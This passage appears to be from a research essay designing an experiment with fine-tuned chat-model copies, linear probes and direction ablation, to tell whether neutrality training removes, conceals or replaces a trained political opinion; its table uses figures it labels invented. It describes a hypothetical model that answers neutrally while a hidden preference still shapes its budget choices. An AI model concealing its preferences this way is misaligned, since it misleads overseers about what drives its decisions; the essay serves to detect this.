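A decisive experiment needs opinions whose history the researcher knows, and the surest way to get them is to train them into the model. The researcher could make a dozen copies of one chat model and choose 200 policy questions. For each question, the researcher would randomly assign each copy to learn one side, the other side, or neither. The same statement would then be the favoured view in some copies and the opposed view in others, so a probe couldn't find the favoured side just by recognising left-wing or right-wing text. The copies taught neither side would serve as controls that never held the opinion.

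Every copy should receive the same amount of opinion training overall, because such training can also change answers on unrelated topics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model to like Southern teams and another to like coastal teams, using fewer than 100 answers each that only named favourite teams. Despite this difference, the two copies' political answers shifted in similar ways. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original model almost always gave 9.

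Next, the researcher fits a probe on 100 of the questions, using each copy's own choices between the two sides as labels, and leaves some copies out for testing. All copies then receive identical neutrality training on the other 100 questions. For each of those, the old probe gives a margin

m = average over wordings of [w·h(old side) − w·h(other side)]

where h is the activation for a statement of that side. If m is positive, the probe still scores the old side higher. In the control copies there is no old side, so the researcher assigns one at random. A probe that guessed would favour the old side on about 50 of the 100 questions, with a standard error of 5 if the questions were independent. Related questions would make the real uncertainty larger.

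As a positive control, the old probe should still work on the first 100 questions, where the copies kept their opinions. A new probe, fitted after neutrality training to the opinions the copies still express, can then find a preference that has moved to a new direction. Those opinions also serve as labels, which can't come from a model's answers on a topic where it has become neutral.

To test whether the opinion still influences the model, the researcher needs tasks that the neutrality training didn't cover, such as dividing a building firm's safety budget between drug tests and better equipment. If copies that once favoured drug testing still give it more money than the controls do, some trace of the opinion affects their choices. If removing the probe's direction eliminates this difference, and removing random directions doesn't, the encoding that the probe reads is probably responsible.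 Steering a copy towards drug testing is informative only if the same steering has less effect on a control.

The table uses invented figures to show what three outcomes might look like. In removal, the preference is gone; in concealment, the model still has it but gives neutral answers; and in replacement, the model now favours the other side. Margins are relative to the average before neutrality training, and percentages show how often the model picks the old side when forced to choose. The controls would have margins of about 0 and percentages of about 50% throughout.

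| Measurement (invented figures) | Before neutrality training | Removal | Concealment | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choices | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Margin, old probe | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Margin, fresh probe | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Budget choices | 75% | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| Budget choices without the probe's direction | 55% | 50% | 52% | 45% |

Real results could fall between these columns. A margin of 0.8 with budget choices at 50% would mean the model still encodes the old preference but doesn't use it in that task. If the old probe scored 0.1 and a fresh one scored 0.9, the encoding would have moved. If both probes scored zero but budget choices stayed at 65%, the copies would still have a preference, in a form the probes can't read.

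The researcher should run the whole test in the default assistant role, then repeat it with short role instructions. A conservative role might make every copy, including the controls, favour one side, which would show only that they can all play a conservative. If copies that had learned opposite sides differed within the same role, that would be evidence of persistence.

Opinions taught in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than those a model picks up over all of pretraining. The researcher could apply the same probes to an opinion the original model already had, but every copy would share it, so none could serve as a control that had never held it.
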